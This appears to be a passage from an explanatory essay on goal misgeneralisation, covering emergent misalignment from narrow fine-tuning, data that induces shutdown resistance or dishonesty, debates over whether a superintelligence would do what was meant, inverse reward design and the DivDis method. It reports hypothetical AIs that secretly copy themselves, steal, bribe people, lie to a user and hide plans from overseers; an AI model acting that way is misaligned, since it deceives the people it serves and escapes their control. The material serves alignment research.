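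Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed during training. They hoped that some runs would settle on a narrower solution, in which the model learned the advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. No run learned the advice as well as the others while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the financial data, the more misaligned it became in general. They tried only a few kinds of schedule for the step size, so narrower solutions may exist that they did not find.

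A rival explanation is that any further training might partly undo the safety training developers give chat models, without the model adopting a broad reading. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too, and it is hard to see how good answers could suggest a harmful character. However, the loss of safety training does not easily explain why insecure code presented as educational had no such effect, or why old bird names would make a model answer as if it were another century, so both processes may be at work.

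The effect is also less uniform than its name suggests. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on examples of an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating character in one domain, then asked them questions in others, including health and car maintenance. Sycophancy and fabrication carried over strongly, but evil carried over comparatively weakly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured amount of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and calls the reason for the broad generalisation contested.

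*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the phenomenon as considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. This was largely an artefact of response length, an accidental cue in the data much like the snow in the wolf pictures. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

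Some of this instability comes from the learner. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from earlier to later checkpoints. The fine-tuning examples were the same each time, so the differences must have come from the model's state before fine-tuning.

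### How far a trained behaviour spreads

A language model can apply one reading of its training examples to some questions and a different reading to others. After training on unsafe advice in one domain, it may give unsafe answers to most questions in that domain and to some questions in others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this by fine-tuning five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asking them about other subjects, such as cooking and do-it-yourself.

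Across models and training settings, the share of unsafe answers in the new domain followed from the share in the training domain by roughly the same rule:

Φ⁻¹(new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(training domain)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β describes how strongly changes in the training domain carry over. In an invented example where α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would also give them to about 16% of do-it-yourself questions. If the medical figure rose to 98%, the do-it-yourself figure would rise to about 50%.

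For each pair of domains, a single line fitted the results of all five models well. When the researchers fitted the line without one of the models, it predicted that model's results less reliably, explaining about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe answers in the median case. The usual ways of restraining a model during training, such as penalising large weights, hardly changed the slope. They reduced unsafe answers elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less of what it was supposed to learn.

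Restricting the training to certain layers had a larger effect. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three, the unsafe behaviour spread less. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they updated only the first three. The choice of layers therefore affected how strongly training on the same examples favoured the broad reading over the narrow one. It made almost no difference for sycophancy, where models that learned to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as much on medical and financial ones, whichever layers the researchers trained.

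The open models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial models, for which the evidence comes mainly from side effects that developers noticed and traced afterwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT and unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors involving creatures. The data fitted both "use such metaphors when being nerdy" and "use such metaphors". The habit spread beyond the personality and was still present in early tests of GPT-5.5.

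The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did. The narrow reading dominated, but a third of the mentions came from other responses, some of which were presumably answers to people who had asked about goblins.

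Whether a habit stays within one personality may depend on how similar that personality is to the model's default one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models under particular opening instructions and checked whether the new behaviour appeared under others. When they first made a model's internal activity under the training instructions more like its activity under the default ones, what it learned afterwards spread more widely to other instructions. Earlier training can therefore change which reading a model adopts from later examples.

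Developers would like to predict such effects from the data before training. Ye and colleagues automated the search for misleading datasets. Their system generated sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each, and kept those that increased one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. It found 6,575 such datasets. One consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The effects of 72% of the datasets also appeared in five other models, the largest eight times the size of the original.

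Ye and colleagues then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, and always answering "resisting shutdown" would have been right for 67% of the datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored 86%, partly because it often gave that answer.

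These datasets came from a search for surprising cases, so we can't infer from their number how often ordinary training data have such effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. But developers have run into the problem without looking for it. Ye and colleagues recount that data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest, and that Anthropic noticed only after releasing it. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the company left that part of the training out of the next version.

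### From these systems to a superintelligence

The experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that when data fit two goals, the learner's own tendencies determine which one it adopts, and that people often guess the outcome wrongly. The claim that an AI trained on videos of happy people would adopt R2, the video reading, is an inference from these results, and the evidence for it is mixed.

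An AI that learned only from the videos, as the CoinRun agent learned from the screen, would be more likely to adopt R2, because it receives the files directly, whereas R1 requires some representation of people who exist outside them. An AI that started as a language model would already know a lot about people and what makes them happy. The fine-tuning results suggest that such a learner favours readings built from concepts it already has, and making people happy may be one of them. But it would also have concepts of videos and of human approval, and in the insecure code case, a model's existing concepts led it away from the intended reading.

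None of these experiments made a system choose between an event and a recording of it, which is the choice that matters most in the video example. Researchers separated the possible goals by moving a coin, recolouring a line or changing the subject of a question. The systems were also too weak to gain much by pursuing a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They add that larger models and more training data often make systems more robust.

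Shah and colleagues use imagined cases to argue that the problem could still become serious. In one, an AI writes software, and people click a "merge" button to accept its work. Its training is consistent with two goals, writing useful software and getting people to click "merge", and for a long time the best way to get clicks is to write useful software. Once it is capable enough, the AI secretly copies itself to other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. This corresponds to the label reading, with the click in place of the label. Shah and colleagues consider the story "quite implausible" as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

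Their other imagined case is an assistant that arranges a woman's social life and has learned to book restaurants because she always used to meet her friends there. When a pandemic begins, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows she would prefer one, but it keeps pressing her to go to a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

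## Whether a superintelligence would know what was meant

The assistant that keeps suggesting restaurants knows what its user wants but acts against it. Many critics of the smiley-face and video examples doubt that a superintelligence could behave like this. To fill the universe with videos, an AI would need an extraordinary grasp of physics and engineering. It would also have to understand people, because they would try to stop it. An AI that can predict their resistance can also work out that they would resist because nobody who sent videos of happy people wanted this. So it seems that the AI either understands the request or is too limited to be dangerous.

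### The charge of contradiction

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In an email to Yudkowsky the same month, Hibbard asked him to choose between claiming that learning from rewards cannot produce intelligence, in which case the system is no threat, and claiming that it can produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness. The second claim would need a general argument, or at least an example with a better design, in which the AI recognises people's emotions as accurately as any human and models what makes each person happy in the long term.

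In his answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as people want. Any computer can tell a picture of a molecular smiley face from a picture of a person by checking whether the two files are identical. Whether they belong in the same class depends on information that is in neither file. He illustrated this by reversing the story of the tanks. The researchers might have wanted a detector of cloudy days, given the network the same photographs with the same labels, and been dismayed when it learned to detect tanks. Even a network the size of a planet would have had this problem, because the photographs and labels fit both goals.

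Hibbard replied that people know what others mean by constantly relying on agreement about how to classify things. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this consensus, which clearly excludes a molecular smiley face from the category of humans.

Hibbard's reply depends on a reward that makes agreement with people one of the AI's goals. Intelligence alone would not have given the AI that goal. Consensus also would not settle the video example, because an AI could perfectly distinguish happy people from videos of them without knowing which it should produce.

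*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) extends the charge of contradiction to a family of scenarios. In one, an AI programmed to maximise human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so Loosemore finds it odd to call the AI superintelligent.

Loosemore argues that such stories make sense only if the AI follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which it never reconsiders a conclusion in the light of its context. A superintelligence would know that its conclusions can be wrong, because its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. If the programmers told it that the plan with the jars conflicted with their intentions and must come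 from a design error, and it replied "I don't care", it would be trusting reasoning it knows to be fallible. Loosemore expects it to notice this contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, denies that Yudkowsky holds this doctrine. In Yudkowsky's view, the AI need not be certain of its conclusions, and it would update its beliefs when people protested. In the video example, an AI with R2 as its goal would learn from the protests that people do not want more videos. But R2 counts videos whether or not anybody wants them, so the AI would have no reason to make fewer. The programmers are right that the design contains an error, but it is an error relative to their intentions, which are not part of R2.

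Loosemore makes a stronger point when he suggests that an AI could include code that compares its motives with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this too, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone's brain without asking first.

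The answer depends on what the checking code requires. Code that awards points for approval also rewards rewiring people to approve, while code that forbids any action until people approve rules out rewiring them without asking. But the second kind of code still has to capture what approval is for, and Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how a safeguard can miss its purpose. It describes an imaginary wish-granting machine with a Regret Button. The designers wanted to prevent regret, but they built the machine to avoid any future in which the user presses the button, so when the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills them.

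### Knowing a wish and having it as a goal

The standard answer to the charge of contradiction is that knowing what someone meant is different from having it as a goal. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized this in a well-known phrase, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that programmers write an AI's first goal while they still understand human values imperfectly, and that this imperfect understanding keeps shaping what the AI does even after the AI fully understands human values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the core of this reasoning.

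MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this with human evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

Suppose one AI has the fixed goal R2, while another has the goal "do what the person showing these meant". Each can choose between a plan that makes people happy off camera, which scores 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, and a plan that generates videos, which scores 0 under R1 and 1 under R2. At first, both AIs believe there is a 20% chance that the person meant R1 and an 80% chance that the person meant R2. The second AI therefore gives the happiness plan an expected score of 0.2 and the video plan 0.8, so it would make videos, as the first AI would.

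Both AIs then read a great deal about people and raise the probability of R1 to 99%. The second AI now scores the happiness plan 0.99 and the video plan 0.01, so it switches to the happiness plan. The first AI has learned the same thing about the person, but it still scores the video plan 1 and the happiness plan 0. This knowledge may even help it make videos, because an AI that can predict people's objections can also hide its plans from them.

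So the standard answer holds if the examples fix the goal before the AI understands the people who chose them, and if the goal doesn't refer to those people. This was true of the CoinRun agent, which had no concept of its designers. The answer is much weaker for an AI whose goal is to do what its teacher meant, because understanding the teacher better changes what that AI tries to do, as Hibbard and Loosemore expected.

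The hard part is giving an AI that goal. If trainers reward behaviour that seems to match what they meant, the rewards also fit the goal of doing whatever the trainers will approve of. If they write the instruction in code, they can make mistakes too, as Yudkowsky warned in a passage that Loosemore quotes. The teacher's meaning may also be incomplete. Someone who sent the videos may never have considered whether to create new happy people or make existing people happier, so even a perfect mind reader would find no answer.

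### What a teacher's choice of examples reveals

An AI trying to do what its teacher meant can learn from the teacher's choice of examples as well as from the labels. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this kind of inference in the late 1990s while studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. Suppose someone is thinking of a rule about the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples. All four numbers fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two", but most people settle on powers of two, because someone thinking of even numbers would probably have included one that isn't a power of two.

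Tenenbaum's model assumes that the teacher picks examples at random from everything the rule covers. If a rule h covers |h| things, the probability of n examples that all fit it is

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

There are 50 even numbers in the range and six powers of two, leaving out 1. Each example therefore has a probability of 1/50 if the rule is "even numbers" and 1/6 if it is "powers of two". After four examples, the evidence favours powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Under this size principle, the evidence favours the rule that covers fewer things among those that fit the examples, and it does so more strongly with every example.

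The principle favours the wrong reading of the videos. Suppose R1 covers every instance of human happiness, R2 covers only videos of it, and videos make up a tenth of all instances. If the teacher could have picked any instance, a particular video is ten times as probable under R2 as under R1. Five videos therefore favour R2 by 10⁵, or 100,000 to 1. An AI that started with odds of 3 to 1 for R1 would end up with odds of about 33,000 to 1 for R2, however clever it was.

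But a teacher who wants people to be happy can't upload a happy person. If the AI knows that the teacher could only send videos, it should compare each video with the other videos the teacher might have sent. The probability of a particular video is then the same under both goals, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1 in favour of R1.

The AI doesn't have to be sure of this. Let c be the probability that the teacher could only send videos, and suppose that it is the same under both goals. After n videos, the evidence favours R2 by

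1 / (c + (1 − c) × (1/10)ⁿ)

However many videos arrive, this can never exceed 1/c.

| What the AI believes about the teacher | After 1 video | After 5 videos | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have picked any instance | 10 to 1 for R2 | 100,000 to 1 for R2 | None |
| 10% chance of being able to send only videos | About 5 to 1 for R2 | Almost 10 to 1 for R2 | 10 to 1 for R2 |
| Could only send videos | Even | Even | Even |

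Even a 10% chance that the teacher could send only videos removes most of the evidence for R2. A teacher who wanted happy people and could send anything would be very unlikely to send a long run of nothing but videos. After seeing such a run, the AI would conclude that, if R1 is the goal, the teacher must have been limited to videos.

Knowing the teacher's limits removes the evidence for R2 but adds none for R1. The AI can get evidence for R1 only from choices that the teacher would have made differently under the two goals. Suppose half the clips are blurred. A teacher who wants happy people ignores picture quality and picks a blurred clip half the time, while a teacher who wants good videos picks one only a fifth of the time. Each blurred clip then favours R1 by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 to 1, and each sharp clip favours R2 by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Together, five blurred clips and five sharp ones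 would favour R1 by about 9 to 1. Inverse reward design uses the same kind of reasoning when it treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted.

This inference can also go wrong if the AI assumes the teacher noticed the blurring, when the teacher wanted good videos and missed it. The AI needs a realistic idea of what people can send, what they notice and what they usually want. It can't get this from five videos, so it has to rely on what it has learned elsewhere.

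### What language models already know

A language model learns a great deal about people before further training shapes how it responds to instructions. This reverses the order in Bensinger's argument, where programmers write the goal before the AI understands what they value.

Barnett argued in 2023 that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values. But he thought they had also expected trouble with a separate task, value identification, which means producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that understood human values might still not provide such a function, because it could lie or stay silent when asked about an outcome. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and Barnett expected that people could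 soon use a successor's answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares as evidence of the earlier view. Soares discussed a story from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, partly because Mickey had left most of what he cared about out of the broom's objective. Barnett did not expect near-future language models to fail dramatically at tasks like this, since GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he had literally asked for.

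Yudkowsky replied under the post that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a goal into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because more information has to get there intact. Barnett answered that he had never claimed GPT-4 cared about human values, which was the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. He was arguing only that it could state those values in a form people could use.

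One commenter suggested that this makes the goal short to write down, since a developer could have a program ask GPT what is good. Another replied that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this solves any part of the problem. Defenders of Barnett called the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the AI's own reasoning and use the same knowledge of the world.

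The defenders are right that access to the AI's reasoning matters. A value function that receives only the information the AI selects could approve a plan to fill the universe with videos because the AI described the plan as "making people happy". A function that used the AI's own model of events would be harder to mislead. But a developer would still have to make the AI follow the function's ratings, and the function would have to remain reliable while a far more capable system searched for plans that would score highly.

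A more technical comment under Barnett's post considers which goal training is likely to produce, and proposes measuring how complex each goal is for a learner that already has a model of the world. Suppose a learner's bias halves the prior probability of a goal for every extra bit needed to describe it. If R1 took 100 bits more than R2 to describe from scratch, it would start out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. A learner that already had the concepts of a happy person and a video might describe either goal in a few bits by pointing to the concepts it needs, which could remove nearly all of R1's disadvantage. R1 has the shorter description in English, but nobody knows whether it would also be shorter in a network's internal code.

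Background knowledge makes R1 easier to represent. It also includes the facts about teachers that the size principle depends on, such as that people send files because they can't send happiness, and that hardly anyone would want a universe full of videos. A current model could give these reasons itself if asked what someone who sent five videos of happy people was likely to want.

These are still beliefs about the teacher, and their effect on the model's actions depends on what its training rewarded. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers to guide training. Stephen McAleese noted in the discussion that this network can start as a copy of the language model, with all its knowledge. Knowledge of what people mean can therefore influence the scores that shape the goal. But the copy also has knowledge of what people are likely to approve of, and training it on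 their ratings rewards accurate predictions of approval.

Some participants questioned whether knowledge and preference are as separate in language models as Yudkowsky assumes. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them, given that training can change how it behaves. Another replied that a model only outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and that the programmers decide what to do with them. But if a program turns those probabilities into actions, the whole system's behaviour can still serve one goal rather than another.

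Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences but doubted that they do so robustly. A robust system would care only about those preferences, and not, for example, about the accuracy of its predictions. It would extend the goal correctly to new situations instead of maximising human approval, and it would still behave well when a more powerful system used it to pursue goals for a long time. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build language models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) without adding separate filters.

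## How a learner can produce the intended goal as a candidate

A language model with a lot of knowledge about people may be able to represent R1, but ordinary training leaves it with a single goal, which could be R2. The AI has to produce R1 as a candidate before it can ask people which goal they meant or pursue a cautious combination of the two.

Armstrong's research programme on concept extrapolation is largely about this step. It starts from what he calls model splintering, where features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a concept built on them no longer works. Franklin and colleagues give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Medicine has since moved to a definition based on the brain, and better technology might force another change. Some concepts also have more than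 one successor. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 18), Armstrong says that the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels, either of which fits the original examples of hot and cold days.

A learner may need to do more than notice when it is unsure, because if it has only one reading of its data, it has nothing to compare that reading with. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that a model which has learned a shortcut also bases its confidence on the shortcut, so it can be very confident and wrong in the cases that matter. For example, the wolf classifier described earlier gave a husky in snow a score of 8, far from the boundary between the two answers.

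Researchers have tried giving the learner a range of possible goals from the start and penalising it for interpreting the examples the same way twice. Another proposal is to make the learner value the causes of what it observes.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she forgets about lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally may later drive into lava.

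The method assumes that Alice wrote her reward function for a particular training environment. She is more likely to have written a given function if it leads to good behaviour there, as judged by her true goal:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here w is the list of weights that Alice's true goal gives to features such as grass and lava, and w̃ is the list she wrote down. The list φ̃ gives the average amount of each feature the robot meets when it follows w̃ in the training environment. Multiplying each amount by its true weight and adding the results gives w·φ̃, the true reward of that behaviour. The number β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she might have written anything, so the robot can learn nothing about her true goal from her function.

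Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true goal:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. Dividing by it prevents a goal from looking likely just because it gives a high reward to all behaviour.

Suppose Alice's function gives 10 points for reaching the target and subtracts 0.1 for each square of dirt. In training, the robot crosses ten squares of dirt and earns 9 points. Her true goal might give each square of lava a weight of 0 or −10, but there is no lava in training, so the robot earns 9 points and Z is the same under both goals. The odds between the two goals therefore don't change, even though Alice's function gives lava a weight of 0.

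Later, the robot can reach the target by crossing four squares of dirt and two of lava, or by taking a detour over twelve squares of dirt. The direct route is worth 9.6 if lava is harmless and −10.4 if it is not, while the detour is worth 8.8 in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst case among the goals it has inferred, so it takes the detour. The robot would also avoid the unfamiliar squares if they might be worth +10 instead, because the worst case would still be −10.4. The researchers acknowledge that such a robot would also stay away from a giant pot of gold.

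In simple grid worlds where the robot could observe each type of terrain directly, the method reliably avoided lava. A second test, which more closely resembles the happy videos, gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the new world, one sensor registered some squares as the target while the other registered them as grass. The robot could not know which sensor Alice's goal depended on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no separate feature for lava. The method still worked well when Alice's function was a weighted sum of those numbers, but it did much worse when her function relied on a classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

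Suppose the people with the videos write down R2, while the AI can obtain videos only by filming people it has made happy. A literal AI would take R2 as its goal. Under inverse reward design, R2 is equally good to have written whether the true goal is R1 or R2, because both goals give the same score to every behaviour possible in training. Both therefore remain candidates, with the same relative odds as before.

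This works only if R1 was already one of the candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, so a goal that starts at 0 stays at 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only goals that are weighted sums of features, and they warn that the method can't be expected to do well unless the prior covers something close to the true goal. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for example, a weighted sum of them probably couldn't express what Alice wants. Similarly, no weighted sum of pixel brightnesses expresses "there is a happy person".

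A list can also include R1 but give it hardly any weight. One commenter on Armstrong's post about the videos argued that a detailed model of the world allows exponentially many goals, so the share that involves happy humans would be exponentially small. Another replied that there would also be exponentially many versions of "make humans happy", and that many of them might turn out well. The share of acceptable goals depends on how many details have to be right. Suppose goals differ in 20 yes-or-no details, which gives about a million possible goals. If people would be happy with any goal that gets two particular details right, a quarter of the goals are acceptable, but if all 20 details have to be right, only one is.

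More varied evidence can help with the weights. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the learner treats them all as observations of one true goal. If one environment contained happy people whom nobody was filming, a designer who wanted R1 would have a reason to write a reward function other than R2 for it.

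Larger problems are difficult because computing Z means working out how the robot would behave under every reward function Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. In a discussion of Armstrong's project outline *Immobile AI makes a move*, one commenter recalled that researchers on at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had tried to scale the method up and found it hard to get working. Another commenter thought inverse reward design would suit the problem because it keeps an explicit distribution over reward functions, but pointed out that Bayesian learning from demonstrations or comparisons would too.

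The outline instead uses the example of an agent that is fixed in place and earns rewards for using a laser to move black cubes to the bottom right of its view. Once the agent can walk around, it might return to its old position and keep moving cubes, or it might turn its head so that a cube appears to move down and to the right. Armstrong wanted the agent to generate both readings of its goal itself, perhaps by rewarding it for finding goals that are very different from each other.

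### Forcing a learner to find different readings

The best-known method of this kind is for classifiers, which don't act on the world. Its results are still relevant to goals, since Shah and colleagues argue that a classifier that has learned a shortcut can be seen as having a misgeneralised goal, such as detecting snow.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognise the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads, which share most of the network but each give their own answer. The training also uses a second, unlabelled set of pictures that includes cows on sand and camels on grass.

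Training adjusts the network to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ L_label(i) + λ₁ × Σ L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ × Σ L_balance(i)

The first sum covers every head, and the second covers every pair of heads. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the later terms.

- L_label(i) measures the errors of head i on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the examples.
- L_MI(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled pictures. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
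- L_balance(i) measures how far the overall proportions of head i's answers on the unlabelled pictures are from an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels.

For two heads whose answers are a and b, the mutual information is

L_MI = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by background, both output "cow" half the time and "camel" the other half. Each of these two combinations contributes 0.5 × log (0.5 / 0.25) to the penalty, which totals log 2, or about 0.69. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four combinations of outputs has a probability of 0.25, which is also the product of the separate probabilities. Every logarithm is then 0, so the penalty is 0.

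If the heads were rewarded only for disagreeing, one could give the opposite of the other's answer on every unlabelled picture, and both would still be using the background. Penalising mutual information discourages this too, because either head's answer can be worked out from the other's. But a head could also escape that penalty by answering "cow" to every unlabelled picture, since a constant answer gives no information about the other head's answers. The balance term is meant to prevent this.

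In a simple test with points on a plane, both heads first learned nearly the same rule and only later diverged. Lee and colleagues then tried three larger datasets, altered so that a shortcut predicted every training label. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is a background of water or land. In the version of CelebA shown here, the task is to recognise whether a celebrity's mouth is slightly open, and the shortcut is lipstick. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is that words such as "never" go with contradictions. The table gives the accuracy on the group of examples the classifier handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. For DivDis, this is the accuracy of the better head, which the researchers picked using 16 extra labels.

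| Dataset | DivDis | Ordinary training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.4% | 7.0% | 50.0% |
| CelebA | 85.6% | 57.0% | 50.0% |
| MultiNLI | 71.5% | 22.8% | 33.3% |

Training two networks separately and keeping the better one reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds. Both networks had the same bias towards simple rules, so the second mostly learned the same reading as the first.

The gain was smaller for a shortcut that the researchers had not created. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave a higher score to a sick patient without a drain than to a healthy one. DivDis raised this rate from 71.7% to 73.7%.

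### What forced diversity depends on

DivDis needs unlabelled examples on which the possible readings disagree. If all the unlabelled cows stood on grass and all the camels on sand, a head that recognised animals would always agree with one that recognised backgrounds. The mutual information between their predictions would be 0.69, so training would penalise the pair of readings that the developers want.

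Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much the mixture matters. They joined pictures of digits to pictures of cars and trucks, and varied how often the digit and the vehicle pointed to the same answer in the unlabelled data. DivDis did best when the two agreed half the time, which is what its penalty assumes. D-BAT, a related method that rewards outright disagreement, did best when the two never agreed. Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates of agreement, and both methods fell to chance as agreement approached 100%.

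*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) examines methods that compare data from several environments. It concludes that if the accidental feature behaves the same way in all of them, the intended feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. An archive of happy videos would have this problem however large it was, because every example in it is a video. The intended feature becomes recoverable when the environments differ in enough ways. In one class of problems, environments that differ twice as much require only about a quarter as many examples, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

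The developers also have to choose the number of heads. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on collages of four small pictures, in which each picture predicted the label perfectly, and tested, for each picture, whether any head had learned to use it. Four heads recovered more of the readings than two did, and the researchers call the correct number of heads crucial. Even with four heads, the best accuracy for the hardest picture was 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Benoit and colleagues, who looked only for the intended reading, saw no meaningful improvement from more than two hypotheses.

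In the AXRP interview, Armstrong explains why there may be no correct number of features. A picture of one zero above another contains hundreds of usable features, because each curve of each digit would be enough to recognise a zero, but people see only two, the upper digit and the lower digit. Pictures with a zero above a one would show that the two digits can differ, while pictures that combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another would make different features important. The unlabelled data therefore determine which readings are worth separating, and Armstrong calls it a human judgement that there are only two.

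Heads can disagree without having found sensible readings. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained groups of three classifiers to disagree about digit images. When one shortcut predicted the labels perfectly, the classifiers contradicted one another with full confidence on virtually every test image. On another set of images, they began to agree more later in training. Groups of five disagreed less, which suggested that they had learned some patterns other than the shortcut.

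A network forced to look for a second reading will still arrive at the one that is easiest for it to find, so the learner's own biases still matter. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of network design and earlier training with the second best cut accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. They could also choose the unlabelled data so that one type of network found the intended reading while another did no better than chance, and then reverse the result with different data.

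### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, introduced a public test of this problem in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture in the HappyFaces dataset shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled set, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and other faces always carry the word "SAD". An ordinarily trained network would tend to classify the images by the text, which is more prominent than the expression. But the labels fit both emotion recognition and text extraction, and the developers could want either, so an algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for each.

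The algorithm also receives an unlabelled set, which includes smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". The benchmark calls these cross-type pictures, and their share of the unlabelled set is the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a mix rate of 10%, 100 are cross-type, and the algorithm isn't told which. A low mix rate makes the task harder and more realistic, since an AI should ideally notice a second reading the first time the expression and the word disagree. The eventual aim is to do this from a single picture, or even from one that the AI only predicts it might see.

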